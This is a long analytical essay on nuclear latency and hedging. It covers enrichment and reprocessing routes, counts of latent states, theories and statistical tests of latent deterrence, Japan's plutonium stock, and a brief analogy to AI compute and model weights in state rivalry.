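# Latent AI capability: what nuclear threshold states suggest about AI rivalry and verified agreements

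## What it means to be able to build a weapon without building it

A state has nuclear latency if it could build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly but has not built one. Latency is much more common than possession. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, though South Africa later dismantled its arsenal. About three times as many have at some time run plants that can produce the explosive material for them. Most research on nuclear politics is about the ten. A smaller body of work covers why the others stop where they do, how close they are to a bomb, and how their position affects their neighbours and allies.

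A state can influence its rivals with a weapon it has not built. On 11 March 1977 General Ivan Kukoč, a senior Yugoslav commander, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and that a world war would follow. He added that whether Yugoslavia ever started to make a bomb depended least of all on Yugoslavia. At the time, the country had some reactors and a small plant near Belgrade that could extract plutonium in laboratory amounts. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tells the story in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* and reads it as a plain attempt to gain influence from the mere prospect of a bomb. North Korea went a step further in the early 2000s, before its first nuclear test. Fuhrmann (2024) recounts in *Influence Without Arms*, a talk on his book of that name, that officials there handed a visiting American weapons scientist a glass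 jar of plutonium metal and told the delegation that it had now seen their deterrent, although it had seen no weapon.

How much such a threat is worth depends partly on what stands behind it, and that is a matter of engineering.

### Two routes to the material

Fuhrmann divides the making of a nuclear weapon into three steps: obtaining fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosive chain reaction), turning it into an explosive device, and fitting the device to a missile or another means of delivery. Specialists widely agree that obtaining the material is by far the hardest.

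One way to get the explosive material for a bomb is to enrich uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which can't serve as a bomb's explosive core. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, now usually by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons-grade uranium is around 90% or higher. But enriching uranium to 5% takes 60% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and enriching it to 20% takes 90% of that work, according to *Nuclear Weapon Risks Briefing* (2025), which draws on the political scientist Vipin Narang.

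A state with a large stock of uranium enriched to 20% is much closer to a bomb than the 20% figure might suggest, because most of the enrichment work is already done. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. At 5% enrichment those 7 sit among 140 atoms, so the plant has already removed 860. To reach 20% it must remove another 105, and to go from there to 90% it must remove only 27 more. This calculation is rough, because real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way and the work is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed.

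The other route uses a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in reactor fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel among highly radioactive waste. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, treats these facilities as central to latency because a state that has neither an enrichment capability nor a large reactor with a reprocessing plant cannot build its own weapon, however good its engineers.

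Building these plants is slow. Sagan reproduces historical averages from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. Of eighteen countries that took an interest in centrifuges, seven reached successful production, after an average of fourteen years. For reprocessing, thirteen of nineteen succeeded, after an average of ten years. *Swords from Plowshares*, a 1977 study led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, estimated that a state that already had the material would need one year to convert it to metal, design and build a weapon, and test it. A state with a reactor but no separated plutonium would need four years, and a state with neither would need at least six. Sagan thinks six years is too low, since the estimate seems to assume willing foreign suppliers and no political obstacles. He also doubts that the laboratory's averages will predict future cases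 well, because they mix rich industrial states with poor ones and don't account for export controls that have tightened over the decades. Even allowing for large errors in both sets of estimates, getting the material takes most of the time.

Civilian nuclear plants give a state the option of building a weapon because the same equipment can be used for both purposes. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapons-grade uranium, and reprocessing plants that recover plutonium for power stations give their owner plutonium that could be used in a weapon. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most of the world's states have renounced nuclear weapons, does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing, as Whitlark and Mehta (2019) point out in *Hedging Our Bets*. The treaty's central bargain gives states without the bomb a right to peaceful nuclear technology and obliges the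 armed states to help them. Wohlstetter's team had already described the problem in 1977 as "nearing the bomb without breaking promises not to make it".

### Capacity, policy and distance

Eisenstadt (2023), in *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy*, defines nuclear latency as the capability to develop nuclear weapons "whether or not intent is present". Sagan separates latency from self-sufficiency, two ideas that earlier writers had blurred. Latency is how quickly a state could get a weapon from where it now stands, and self-sufficiency is how far it could do so without outside help. No state has ever been wholly self-sufficient, since even the American and Soviet programmes drew on foreign scientists or spies.

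Hedging is a deliberate policy of keeping open the option to build a weapon without building one. A state can have latency without hedging. The Netherlands, for example, hosts enrichment plants through Urenco, a company under British, Dutch and German ownership, and Whitlark and Mehta count the country among the few latent states that never had a weapons programme. Eisenstadt summarises hedging as latency plus intent, but his longer definition also includes states that only appear to maintain a viable option. On that definition, a government can hedge with limited technical capability if others overestimate it, and General Kukoč's warning may have been an example.

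The idea of hedging became established in the literature through an attempt to explain a failed forecast. In the 1960s experts predicted dozens of nuclear-armed states, and in 2002 Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again* examined why they had not appeared. Many states that had begun pursuing the bomb had turned back or held off, which Levite credited mainly to the United States for creating a political climate that encouraged restraint. But he also argued that much of what looked like renunciation was hedging, a position between pursuing the bomb and giving it up. The difference matters for prediction because a hedging state can resume its pursuit, and Levite expected that some would under certain circumstances. He returned to the subject in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (2019).

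Narang has since divided hedging more finely. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, treated it as one of four strategies, next to sprinting openly for the bomb, hiding the effort, and pursuing it under the shelter of a major power. His 2022 book, *Seeking the Bomb*, splits hedging into three types, and Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of the book, sets out the tests that separate them:

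- If a state faces no acute security threat, Narang expects **technical hedging**. The state develops relevant technology and leaves the matter there, "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never". Argentina and Brazil are the examples in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*.
- If it does face such a threat and a great power has formally guaranteed its security, he expects **insurance hedging**. The state shortens its path to the bomb in case the guarantee fails, and may let its protector know as much. Japan and Germany belong here.
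- If it faces a threat, has no guarantor, and lacks a domestic consensus for the bomb, he expects **hard hedging**. The state stands ready and the decision waits on politics at home. MIT's examples are Sweden and Switzerland.

Once a state in the last position reaches a consensus, it moves from hedging to active pursuit. Narang thinks most future pursuit will be hidden, because few remaining candidates are strong enough to sprint in the open. The scheme is useful because it identifies what would change a hedger's mind: a new threat, a wavering ally or a shift in domestic opinion. Its weakness, as Shaw points out, is that Narang studied states that had explored the possibility of nuclear weapons, so his theory doesn't cover the majority that never did. It cannot explain why a state with an enrichment plant might have no interest in a bomb.

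Threshold status is latency so advanced that only a few short steps remain. Eisenstadt treats it as a spectrum. The "borderline" state, at the far end, has enough highly enriched uranium for at least one bomb and the skill to finish the job in perhaps weeks. In 2023 he placed Iran a little short of that. Breakout time is the time a state would need to go from its present position to the forbidden or feared capability. Nuclear specialists usually use the term more narrowly, for the time needed to make enough weapons-grade material for one device in declared plants. Building the device takes more time, so a breakout time of two weeks does not mean a bomb in two weeks. The estimate also leaves out secret plants. Eisenstadt calls the secret route "sneak-out" and lists Libya, Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran as states that tried it and were caught before they succeeded.

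### How many latent states there are

Counts of latent states differ widely because they follow different rules. The political scientist Stephen Meyer counted 34 for 1982, using ten indicators of industry and expertise. Some of these were indirect, such as taking three years of running a research reactor as evidence that a state had nuclear engineers. Similarly, he took making cars, or assembling cars and making radios or television sets, as evidence of specialists in explosives and electronics. Richard Stoll updated the list, assumed that any state could buy uranium on the market, and counted 48 for 1992. Neither count measured whether a state could make fissile material. Sagan points out that in a later version, by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, Trinidad and Tobago was rated as having more nuclear latency in 2001 than North Korea, which tested a bomb five years later.

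Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, followed Sagan's advice and counted enrichment and reprocessing plants. They started with the 69 countries that had operated at least one research reactor, reasoning that a state without one was very unlikely to build anything more advanced. They then searched the open record country by country, including a plant if construction had started and at least two independent sources confirmed it. To rule a country out, they wanted five sources saying that it had never pursued such a plant. The final dataset contains 241 plants built between 1939 and 2012. Their main analysis counts any state with at least one such plant in operation as able to build nuclear weapons. By that rule, 31 countries have had the capacity, and 10 of them went on to build arsenals.

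The rule is lenient, as Fuhrmann and Tkach admit. Two fifths of the plants were of laboratory size, and Yugoslavia qualifies because of a few such facilities. Two nuclear engineers, Nelson and Sprecher, used a stricter rule. They counted only unarmed states with large-scale production plants and found five: Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands. Their count leaves out South Africa, which could make bomb material on a smaller scale and had done so. Later work has kept the 2015 approach and refined it. Whitlark and Mehta count 32 states, and Fuhrmann's 2024 data has 33, which he sorts by how much material they could make. According to Sverre Lodgaard's review of Fuhrmann's book, thirteen reached only partial latency, meaning gram quantities, ten could make enough for at least one bomb, and ten became armed. For most purposes the group that matters is the ten that could make enough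 for a bomb but did not become armed, which is less than a third of the total.

### What rivals do not know

A count of a state's plants gives a rival only part of what it wants to know. Rivals can be unsure what the state has, what it intends, and how fast it could build a weapon. Ambiguity here means uncertainty about any of these, whether the state tolerates it or creates it on purpose.

A state's capability consists of its plants, its material and its progress on a weapon, and states often keep these secret. According to Fuhrmann and Tkach, 21 of the 31 countries that built enrichment or reprocessing plants built at least one covertly, and some plants may still be missing from their data. Intelligence services can also misjudge a state's progress. Sagan notes that after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's covert programme turned out to be much closer to a weapon than the CIA had estimated.

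A state's intentions can remain unclear even when its nuclear plants are in full view. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan can all make fissile material, yet Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, observes that few if any foreign observers think they are racing to build a bomb. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* contrasts Germany's share in Urenco, which worries almost nobody, with Iran's enrichment, which worries many people. These judgments rest on alliances, past conduct and trust, and scholars can disagree about them long afterwards. Whitlark and Mehta, for example, put Spain among the states with purely civilian motives, but Fuhrmann cites a 1987 report in the newspaper *El País* that Spanish officials saw their nuclear capacity as a powerful deterrent against countries in North Africa. Sagan, following the political scientist Itty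 Abraham, notes that a government may also be ambivalent, with leaders divided or undecided about the bomb. I think this possibility deserves more attention than it gets. In such cases, even the best intelligence could not reveal a settled intention, because there would be none.

Even someone who knows a state's nuclear facilities and intentions can't be sure how quickly it could build a weapon. In 2006 Robert Harney and colleagues divided the work of building a first uranium bomb into 196 tasks and estimated that a state with a prototype enrichment plant would still need 216 weeks, about four years. Sagan doubts that such estimates apply across states, and concludes that any general measure of latency is likely to be "a chimera". Harney's schedule allows forty weeks for finalising the design and twenty-four for checking the speed of the gun that fires one piece of uranium into another, and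 a government in a hurry, or with a stolen design, could shorten both. Politics can also slow a programme. In the 1960s Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, kept his nuclear programme short of money, partly because its head was an ally of his chief rival.

The two responses to these doubts that matter most here are preventive attack and verification. A preventive attack is force used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas pre-emption answers an attack that seems about to come. Israel bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, when neither country had a bomb. Verification is checking, by inspection, measurement or intelligence, that a state keeps to an agreement. In the nuclear field the main inspector is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safeguards, together with regional ones, covered about half of all enrichment and reprocessing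 plants at the end of 2012. Inspectors can weigh uranium and count centrifuges, then work out how fast the declared plants could produce enough material for a bomb. Work on the weapon itself leaves much less to measure, and intentions can't be measured at all. Eisenstadt doubts that inspectors could have checked the clauses of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran that banned work on a weapon.

Analysts now apply these ideas to artificial intelligence, and a proposal for European AI latency uses the term itself. Developers train and run AI models on compute, which means chips, data centres and the electricity to power them. Like a centrifuge plant, compute has both civilian and military uses, and a state that has plenty of it for commercial reasons could turn it to something its rivals fear. Their greatest fear is usually a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time, that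 they do not know about or cannot match. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers produced by training, and whoever holds a copy can run it. So a rival may again be unsure what a state has, what it means to do with it, and how quickly it could do more. The physical similarity is weaker. Enriched uranium takes years to accumulate and inspectors can weigh it, while a copy of a model's weights fits on a few disks and leaves the original in place.

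## How unbuilt weapons deter, and why they also provoke

The idea that a state could deter attack with weapons it has not assembled began as a proposal for disarmament. In his 1984 book *The Abolition*, the writer Jonathan Schell suggested that the nuclear powers take their warheads apart but keep the ability to rebuild them. A state considering an attack would know that its victim could rearm and strike back, so the threat of retaliation would remain while the risk of an accidental launch fell. The strategist Colin Gray called the idea "appallingly poor", and the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz thought such a world would be unstable. Once one state began to rearm, Waltz argued, the others would hurry to do the same before it could use its lead.

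Schell and his critics were arguing about a world nobody has seen, so evidence could not settle their dispute. Fuhrmann's book takes up a question that history can help answer, which is whether the ability to build the bomb has given any security since 1945 to states that did not build it. He concludes that it sometimes has, under conditions that are hard to meet.

The chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* starts from deterrence in general. A threat deters only if the state making it can do harm, its rival sees some chance that it will, and the rival believes it can escape the harm by holding back. The economist Thomas Schelling described the last condition as a promise inside the threat. "One more step and I shoot" implies that the speaker won't shoot if the other person stops. Nuclear-armed states rarely have to worry about this promise, because few people expect an unprovoked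 nuclear strike. A state that threatens to acquire the bomb does, since its rival may suspect that it will build the bomb anyway.

### Three kinds of threat

The mildest threat is to build a bomb, with no suggestion of using it. Fuhrmann calls this deterrence by proliferation. A new arsenal punishes other states by limiting what they can do. The United States was freer to use force against Iraq in 2003 and Libya in 2011 because neither country had nuclear weapons, whereas removing North Korea's leader by force would now be extremely risky. New arsenals also make accidents more likely, and a leader who provokes another country into building one may face political consequences at home. In 1961 Nasser declared that Egypt would get atomic weapons, whatever it took, if Israel built them. In 1974 the Shah of Iran made a similar threat, which the American ambassador read as a warning to countries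 such as Israel and Egypt. Nasser's threat did not stop Israel, which most observers believe had assembled its first bomb by 1967, and Egypt never built one.

In deterrence by delayed attack, a state threatens to finish a bomb after a war has begun and then use it. The threat depends on the war lasting long enough. Fuhrmann argues that even states that already have nuclear weapons tend to consider using them late in a war, when their conventional forces are not winning. Richard Nixon's nuclear alert of October 1969, the first serious American attempt to bring nuclear weapons to bear on the Vietnam War, came about four years after American combat troops arrived. A government that expects a long war therefore has some reason to fear an opponent that could finish a bomb before the war ends.

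Deterrence by doubt works if rivals can't rule out that the state already has a weapon. Fuhrmann's example is the Gulf War. Iraq began a crash programme in August 1990, just after it invaded Kuwait, and hoped to have a bomb by April 1991. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American-led coalition, wondered whether his troops would meet a nuclear device in the desert. Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, later wrote that Iraq's drive for a bomb had hung over the preparations for war. This is weak evidence of deterrence, because the coalition attacked anyway and freed Kuwait by the end of February, but it does show that commanders took the possibility seriously. Fuhrmann leaves Israel out of this category after 1967 because almost everyone has treated it as armed since then.

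A threat to build a weapon is easier to believe than a threat to use one, because the state would lose less by carrying it out, but it frightens rivals less. The three threats also depend on rivals believing different things, so strengthening one may undermine another. A state that convinces everyone it has no bomb, for example, reassures them but can no longer deter them through doubt about whether it has one.

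### Delay, cost and fear

The most obvious obstacle to deterring with unbuilt weapons is that the punishment comes late. A rival may not think that far ahead, and Michael Quinlan, a former British defence ministry official, thought it imprudent to rely on leaders everywhere doing so. Or the rival may expect to win first. Germany and the Soviet Union overran Poland in 1939 in little more than a month, and a latent state facing an invasion that fast would need to finish a bomb within days. The threat also fails in a longer war if the defender needs five years to build a weapon and the attacker expects to win in four. For this reason Fuhrmann regards real weapons as better protection against invasion and latency as useful mainly against lesser dangers.

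Delay also makes the punishment seem smaller. Fuhrmann takes this point from criminology, where researchers have found that a punishment deters less when it comes long after the crime. A leader who provokes a neighbour into building a bomb may enjoy the political benefits now and be out of office when the bomb appears. Delay matters most for threats to proliferate, because they would do the rival only modest harm even if carried out at once, whereas a nuclear strike would be horrific even eighteen months late.

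Carrying out a threat to build the bomb would also hurt the latent state. The Brookings Institution, an American research centre, estimated that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on its nuclear forces between 1940 and 1996. A small arsenal would cost far less, but its owner could expect sanctions and trouble with its allies. The state could also carry out the threat only once, since it can't threaten to build a bomb it already has. Using a nuclear weapon would do its owner much more harm, so rivals have reason to doubt both threats to build the bomb and threats to use it.

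Latency can also frighten a rival into acting early. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered a preventive attack on another state's nuclear plants. A rival that expects to be weaker in ten years may instead start a fight over a border or an island while it still has the advantage. It may also start its own bomb programme. Two latent rivals that each fear the other will arm first have the problem Waltz described.

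### What makes the threat work

In Fuhrmann's theory, a known ability to make fissile material, high stakes, and restraint reduce these problems. Rivals must know about the ability, because a secret plant cannot influence them. Having a plant shortens the delay. It also shows that the state is serious, because getting one takes money and loses goodwill. When South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, the American ambassador in Seoul recommended telling the South Korean government that the whole security relationship was at stake.

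Fuhrmann illustrates the value of an active programme by comparing Argentina and Belgium in the early 1980s. If both had raced for the bomb, the race would have been close and Belgium might have won. But Belgium had closed its reprocessing plant in 1974 and no longer had an active programme, whereas Argentina announced in 1983 that it had enriched uranium. Other governments worried about an Argentine bomb but showed little concern about a Belgian one. So how much rivals think about a state's potential weapon is separate from how fast the state could build one, and seems to account for much of the effect on their behaviour.

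He also expects such plants to discourage attacks. A state that has mastered enrichment usually has many sites, and its scientists can rebuild what an attacker destroys. Centrifuges are also easy to move. Libya shifted its machines to a new site in 2002 because it feared a strike, and before the Gulf War an Iraqi scientist buried centrifuge parts in his garden. Attackers have also tended to strike before a site holds radioactive material, to avoid spreading it. These obstacles did not stop Israel and the United States from bombing Iran's enrichment plants in 2025.

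High stakes make a state's threat to build nuclear weapons believable. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006, Japan sent up fighters, but nobody could have expected it to build nuclear weapons in response. By contrast, during the Falklands War of 1982, US National Security Council staff warned that a humiliating defeat by Britain would virtually guarantee that Argentina acquired a nuclear weapons capability.

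Restraint means convincing rivals that the state will stay unarmed if they leave it alone. A government can join the NPT, accept inspections, and avoid work that has no civilian justification, such as work on explosives or a test site. This lowers a rival's incentive to attack. It also keeps the threat to proliferate effective, because the rival still has something to lose. Restraint may not stop a rival from arming if its main concern is another country. North Korea probably expected its first nuclear test to make South Korea want a bomb, but it was more worried about the United States.

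Fuhrmann expects latent deterrence to fail if a state has no enrichment or reprocessing plant, or if the dispute is minor. If the state has a plant, the stakes are high and it shows restraint, its threats to proliferate or retaliate later may work, and its rivals probably won't attack or arm in response. A state that races for the bomb gives up the threat to proliferate. It may still deter rivals by threatening delayed attack or by leaving them in doubt about its capabilities, but it runs a higher risk of provoking a strike or an arms race.

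Fuhrmann claims only that success is possible, and he expects the benefits to be small and irregular even in good conditions. This is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute with any single case, since an attack on a restrained state is consistent with it. Historical evidence could contradict the theory's comparative prediction that restrained states should do better after they become latent and racing states should not.

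### Latency as a bargaining chip

Some states have tried to use their ability to build a bomb to force concessions from a superpower, as well as to deter rivals. Volpe (2023) examines when this works, since some states have succeeded and many others have failed. According to the Carnegie Endowment's (2018) summary of his argument, the threat alone is not enough, but the target may give way if the state also promises to give up nuclear weapons in return.

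*Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) describes a sweet spot, a level of capability at which others can believe both a state's threat to build a bomb and its promise to stop. A state with too little capability makes an empty threat, because everyone knows it is many years from a bomb. As its capability grows, the threat becomes easier to believe but the promise becomes harder to believe. Fuhrmann reports Volpe's view that the promise becomes a problem once a state can produce fissile material and turn it into a weapon. Other governments then see the bomb as inevitable, and a convincing sign of restraint would require more sacrifice than the state will accept.

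A calculation with invented figures shows why a state partway to a bomb has the most leverage. Suppose Washington puts the chance that such a state will get a bomb at 60% if Washington refuses its demand and 10% if Washington agrees. Agreeing cuts the risk by 50 percentage points, which may be worth a large concession. For a state that has hardly begun, the two figures might be 5% and 2%, so a concession would achieve almost nothing. For a state a few weeks from a weapon, they might be 95% and 80%. The threat is very believable, but agreeing would cut the risk by only 15 points. The state's leverage comes from the gap between the two chances, which can be small both early and late in a weapons program. Deterrence by proliferation depends on the same gap.

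A state may reach this bargaining position without planning to. The Carnegie Endowment describes determined proliferators forced to negotiate by outside pressure or technical trouble. Such a state can use a programme that had become a burden to bargain for a deal that eases sanctions, averts an attack or preserves some of its nuclear facilities. The other side may struggle to tell whether the state has changed course or is buying time, because it may offer the same terms in either case.

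Volpe and Fuhrmann disagree about what happens as a state gets close to having a bomb. Fuhrmann predicts that its influence grows, and that plants large enough to supply a weapon bring more influence than a laboratory. He thinks the state can still reassure others even then by joining treaties and avoiding weapons work. They differ partly because Volpe's states are trying to get something from Washington, while Fuhrmann's are mainly trying to avoid attack. Even an attacker that distrusts every promise has to worry about a nearly finished bomb, because the state might finish it and use it against the attacker.

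In 2025 Fuhrmann wrote in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, that most American allies who doubt American protection don't build nuclear weapons, although France did. Instead, they raise the possibility in the hope that Washington will strengthen its commitment. He quoted Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the IAEA, who called the capability alone "the best deterrence".

In *Atomic Ambiguity*, Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022) come closest to testing the bargaining argument statistically. They used event data, which record individual dealings between governments, to study how latency affects American offers of cooperation. The United States made more offers to states that openly ran laboratory-scale enrichment or reprocessing plants, and fewer to states that made a concerted effort to hide plants at laboratory or pilot scale. They think that uncertainty about a latent state's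 intentions gives Washington a reason to engage, and that its offers may help to prevent proliferation. The result fits Volpe's sweet spot, since small, open plants leave room for both a threat and a promise. But it is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way, because a country on good terms with Washington has less reason to hide its laboratories.

### Tests against the historical record

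Leaders believe that latency is useful. In a secret 1978 document, Brazil's National Security Council credited it with increasing the country's political and economic bargaining power, and Fuhrmann found similar beliefs in other governments. Christopher Ford, a critic of this view who later became an American assistant secretary of state, wrote in 2010 that real weapons must count for more than potential ones. But in December 2024 remarks on his website, New Paradigms Forum, he accepted that countries on the brink of a weapon seem to gain some deterrence. This evidence doesn't show whether latency changes how rivals behave, which the statistical studies try to measure.

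Fuhrmann and Tkach ran the first such test in 2015 to demonstrate their data on enrichment and reprocessing plants. They added latency to an existing model of nuclear weapons and conflict. For every pair of states in every year from 1945 to 2000, the model estimates the chance that one started a militarised dispute with the other, which could be a threat, a show of force or an attack. Each direction counts separately, so Iraq acting against Iran is a different case from Iran acting against Iraq. A dispute was nearly 40% less likely when the potential target was latent, with the other factors held at their averages. This result remained after they accounted for which states were pursuing weapons. Latent states also appeared 77% more likely to start disputes, but this effect was no longer statistically significant after the same adjustment. Fuhrmann and Tkach described these findings as preliminary.

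Two years later Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, came close to the opposite conclusion. They used a different design and looked at violent disputes and several bargaining outcomes. Latent states were no less likely to become targets and no better at forcing concessions. They were also more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes. Mehta and Whitlark write in their summary that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". The 2015 nuclear deal left Iran latent, and they expected this to hurt Iran's economy and security more than it helped. They thought this should calm fears that the deal would make Iran more influential.

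Later retests have not settled the dispute. *When personalism matters* (2024), which covers pairs of states from 1945 to 2000 and uses the same data on latency, found that latent states were again targeted less often. This held even when the analysis compared each pair only with itself at other times, which removes fixed differences between countries. Latent states also started more disputes. With latency, the chance that a state would start a dispute with a particular other state in a given year rose from about 15 to about 21 in 100,000, a 40% increase from a very low base. In the stricter within-pair comparison, this increase only just passed the loosest usual test of statistical significance.

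This extra aggression came mainly from regimes where one ruler governs almost without checks. On a scale of personal rule from 0 to 1, the effect of latency on starting disputes became distinguishable from zero only above about 0.66. Few countries score near the middle of the scale, so there is little evidence of how the change happens. The same paper reviews a study that scored leaders by how hawkish they were. In that study, latency made states more likely to start disputes under both hawks and doves, but it had no clear effect on whether other states targeted them.

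Fuhrmann (2024) redesigned the test for his book *Reaping Rewards*, measuring how four outcomes change when a state becomes latent: fatal military disputes, international crises, agreement in foreign policy, and the number of American troops on the state's soil. He pairs or weights states so that those that became latent resemble those that did not, then compares how the two groups changed over the same years. Unlike the 2015 study, the book separates restrained programmes from racing ones.

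He gave the clearest figures for foreign-policy agreement, which he measured by how similarly rivals voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010. When a state with a restrained programme became latent, agreement with its rival improved by 8% to 12%, and the improvement lasted at least six years. When the state was racing for a bomb, agreement worsened by 10% to 32%. Restrained latent states also went through fewer crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Restrained states that were American allies received more American troops after a short delay. For racing states, he found arms races, a significant risk of preventive attack and much less reliable deterrence. This comparison could have contradicted his theory, but the results matched his predictions. Voting at the United Nations has low stakes, however, and a rival that votes with a state more often may still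 be willing to attack it.

### Why the results differ

Simple comparisons between latent states and others can mislead because states don't become latent at random. Latency will look more dangerous than it is if the latent states were already facing danger, and safer if they are rich, stable countries with strong allies, such as the Netherlands. In *When personalism matters*, a state under personal rule had about a 10% chance of being latent in a given year, compared with 5% for other states. Such rulers also start more wars, so a study that ignores personal rule will wrongly attribute some of those wars to latency.

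Fuhrmann's before-and-after design controls for differences that stay the same over time, but it can't fully separate the effects of latency from those of other changes that happen at the same time. For example, he reads the extra American troops as Washington's attempt to reassure an ally that is getting close to a bomb, which agrees with Volpe's account of how weaker states bargain. But an ally might build an enrichment plant and receive more troops because its neighbour is becoming more threatening, and the delay between the plant and the troops fits both explanations.

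The datasets also contain far fewer cases than their size suggests. They pair every state with every other, but only about thirty countries have ever become latent. When Argentina started enriching uranium, its status changed at once in every pair with a possible attacker. Fuhrmann and Tkach calculate uncertainty as if each ordered pair were a separate source of information, which probably makes their result look firmer than it is. The study of hawkish leaders used one row per country and year, accounted for similarities between a country's years, and found no effect on targeting. The studies also differ in other ways, so this can't be the whole explanation for their different results.

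The evidence for deterrence also depends on which disputes are counted. The standard list of militarised disputes includes Russia's brief flight into Japanese airspace in 2006. Under Fuhrmann's own theory, latency can't deter anything so minor, so including such incidents should hide any real deterrent effect. But the nearly 40% reduction comes from this broad list, and Mehta and Whitlark found no effect when they looked only at violent disputes, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Either the early result reflected something else about latent states, or violent disputes are too rare for an effect to show.

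Finally, the studies disagree partly because most of them estimate a single average effect. Fuhrmann and Tkach accounted for weapons programmes, but they did not test whether latency works differently for states that have one. If restrained states gain from latency and racing states lose, the average will depend on how many of each a study includes. Fuhrmann's later division of latent states fixes this, but it depends on a difficult judgement about their intentions. He admits that he recorded what latent states were doing, while deterrence depends on what their rivals believed. Israeli officials, for instance, have disagreed about what Iran wants. Fuhrmann now regards the statistics as secondary to his twenty case studies.

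The evidence so far is reasonably strong that racing for a bomb worsens relations with rivals, but weaker that restrained latency prevents violence. Fuhrmann argues that latency also helps limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because more states would have built a bomb if stopping short had brought them no benefit. That claim is plausible but hard to test.

Fuhrmann reviewed his position in August 2026 and kept it. He gives the same three conditions for success, though he calls the path rocky and uncertain, and he still thinks Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are the best placed to meet them. He adds that American allies could direct such threats at adversaries like China. All three countries have an American security guarantee, so if nobody attacks them it is hard to tell how much their latency contributed. States without such a guarantee have more need of their own deterrent, but they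 are often in open conflict with the neighbours they would have to reassure.

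## Japan and South Africa: inspected capacity and a concealed arsenal

Japan and South Africa made opposite choices about what other governments could see. Inspectors measure Japan's plutonium and the government publishes the stock to the kilogram, so rivals mainly have to guess what a future Japanese government might do with it. South Africa hid its weapons programme. It completed six nuclear devices between 1979 and 1989 and admitted this only in 1993, after dismantling them.

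### How Japan came to own so much plutonium

Japan has little fuel of its own, and from the 1950s its planners intended to get part of the country's energy from plutonium. Fast breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume, would stretch imported uranium much further. Japanese utilities sent spent fuel to reprocessing plants in Britain and France, and Japan opened its own plant at Tokai in 1977. The United States had supplied much of the fuel and had a say over its reprocessing. It objected to Tokai before letting the plant start, and in a 1988 agreement it gave long-term advance consent to reprocessing.

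The plants went on separating plutonium, but the reactors meant to use it never entered regular service. Monju, the prototype breeder, leaked sodium in 1995 and hardly ran again, and the government decided in 2016 to scrap it. The fallback was to mix the plutonium with uranium to make MOX (mixed oxide) fuel and burn it in ordinary reactors. Japan shut its reactors down after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and only a few of those that take MOX have restarted. A much larger reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, originally due to open in 1997, was still unfinished in early 2025. Japan has a policy of shrinking its stock, but NEI Magazine's *Japan Updates MOX Fuel Plans* (2025) points out that the reduction depends on Rokkasho and on a MOX factory there. Relying on Rokkasho is awkward because the reprocessing plant will also separate more plutonium.

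The Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026) gives Japan's latest official plutonium figures. The IAEA measures such stocks in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the IAEA can't rule out a bomb being made, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium.

| Location at the end of 2025 | Separated plutonium (kg) | Significant quantities (rounded) |
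|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9,911 | 1,240 |
| United Kingdom | 21,693 | 2,710 |
| France | 12,788 | 1,600 |
| Total | 44,392 | 5,550 |

During 2025 Japan separated no plutonium and burned none. The stock of separated plutonium in Japan still grew by about 1,280 kilograms, or 160 significant quantities, because finished MOX fuel arrived from France for two reactors at Takahama. No other country without nuclear weapons that reports under the same guidelines has a comparable stock at home. Germany, Belgium and Switzerland each reported almost none for the end of 2024. Japan's spent fuel contains another 201 tonnes of unseparated plutonium.

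Dividing Japan's plutonium stock by eight kilograms per bomb makes the country look closer to an arsenal than it is. More than three quarters of the plutonium is in Britain and France, where Japan could not get it quickly. The plutonium in Japan is mostly mixed with uranium, and some is already in finished fuel assemblies, so chemists would have to extract it again. Only about 67% of this plutonium consists of the isotopes that fission most readily, compared with over 90% in weapons-grade plutonium. Weapon designers can use such material, but its extra heat and stray neutrons make their job harder. For planning purposes, the IAEA assumes a state could turn fresh mixed uranium-plutonium oxide (MOX) into metal bomb parts in one to three weeks. This estimate applies only if the state has already built the workshops and tested the non-nuclear components, and nobody has produced evidence that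 Japan has done either.

### Inspectors and the American guarantee

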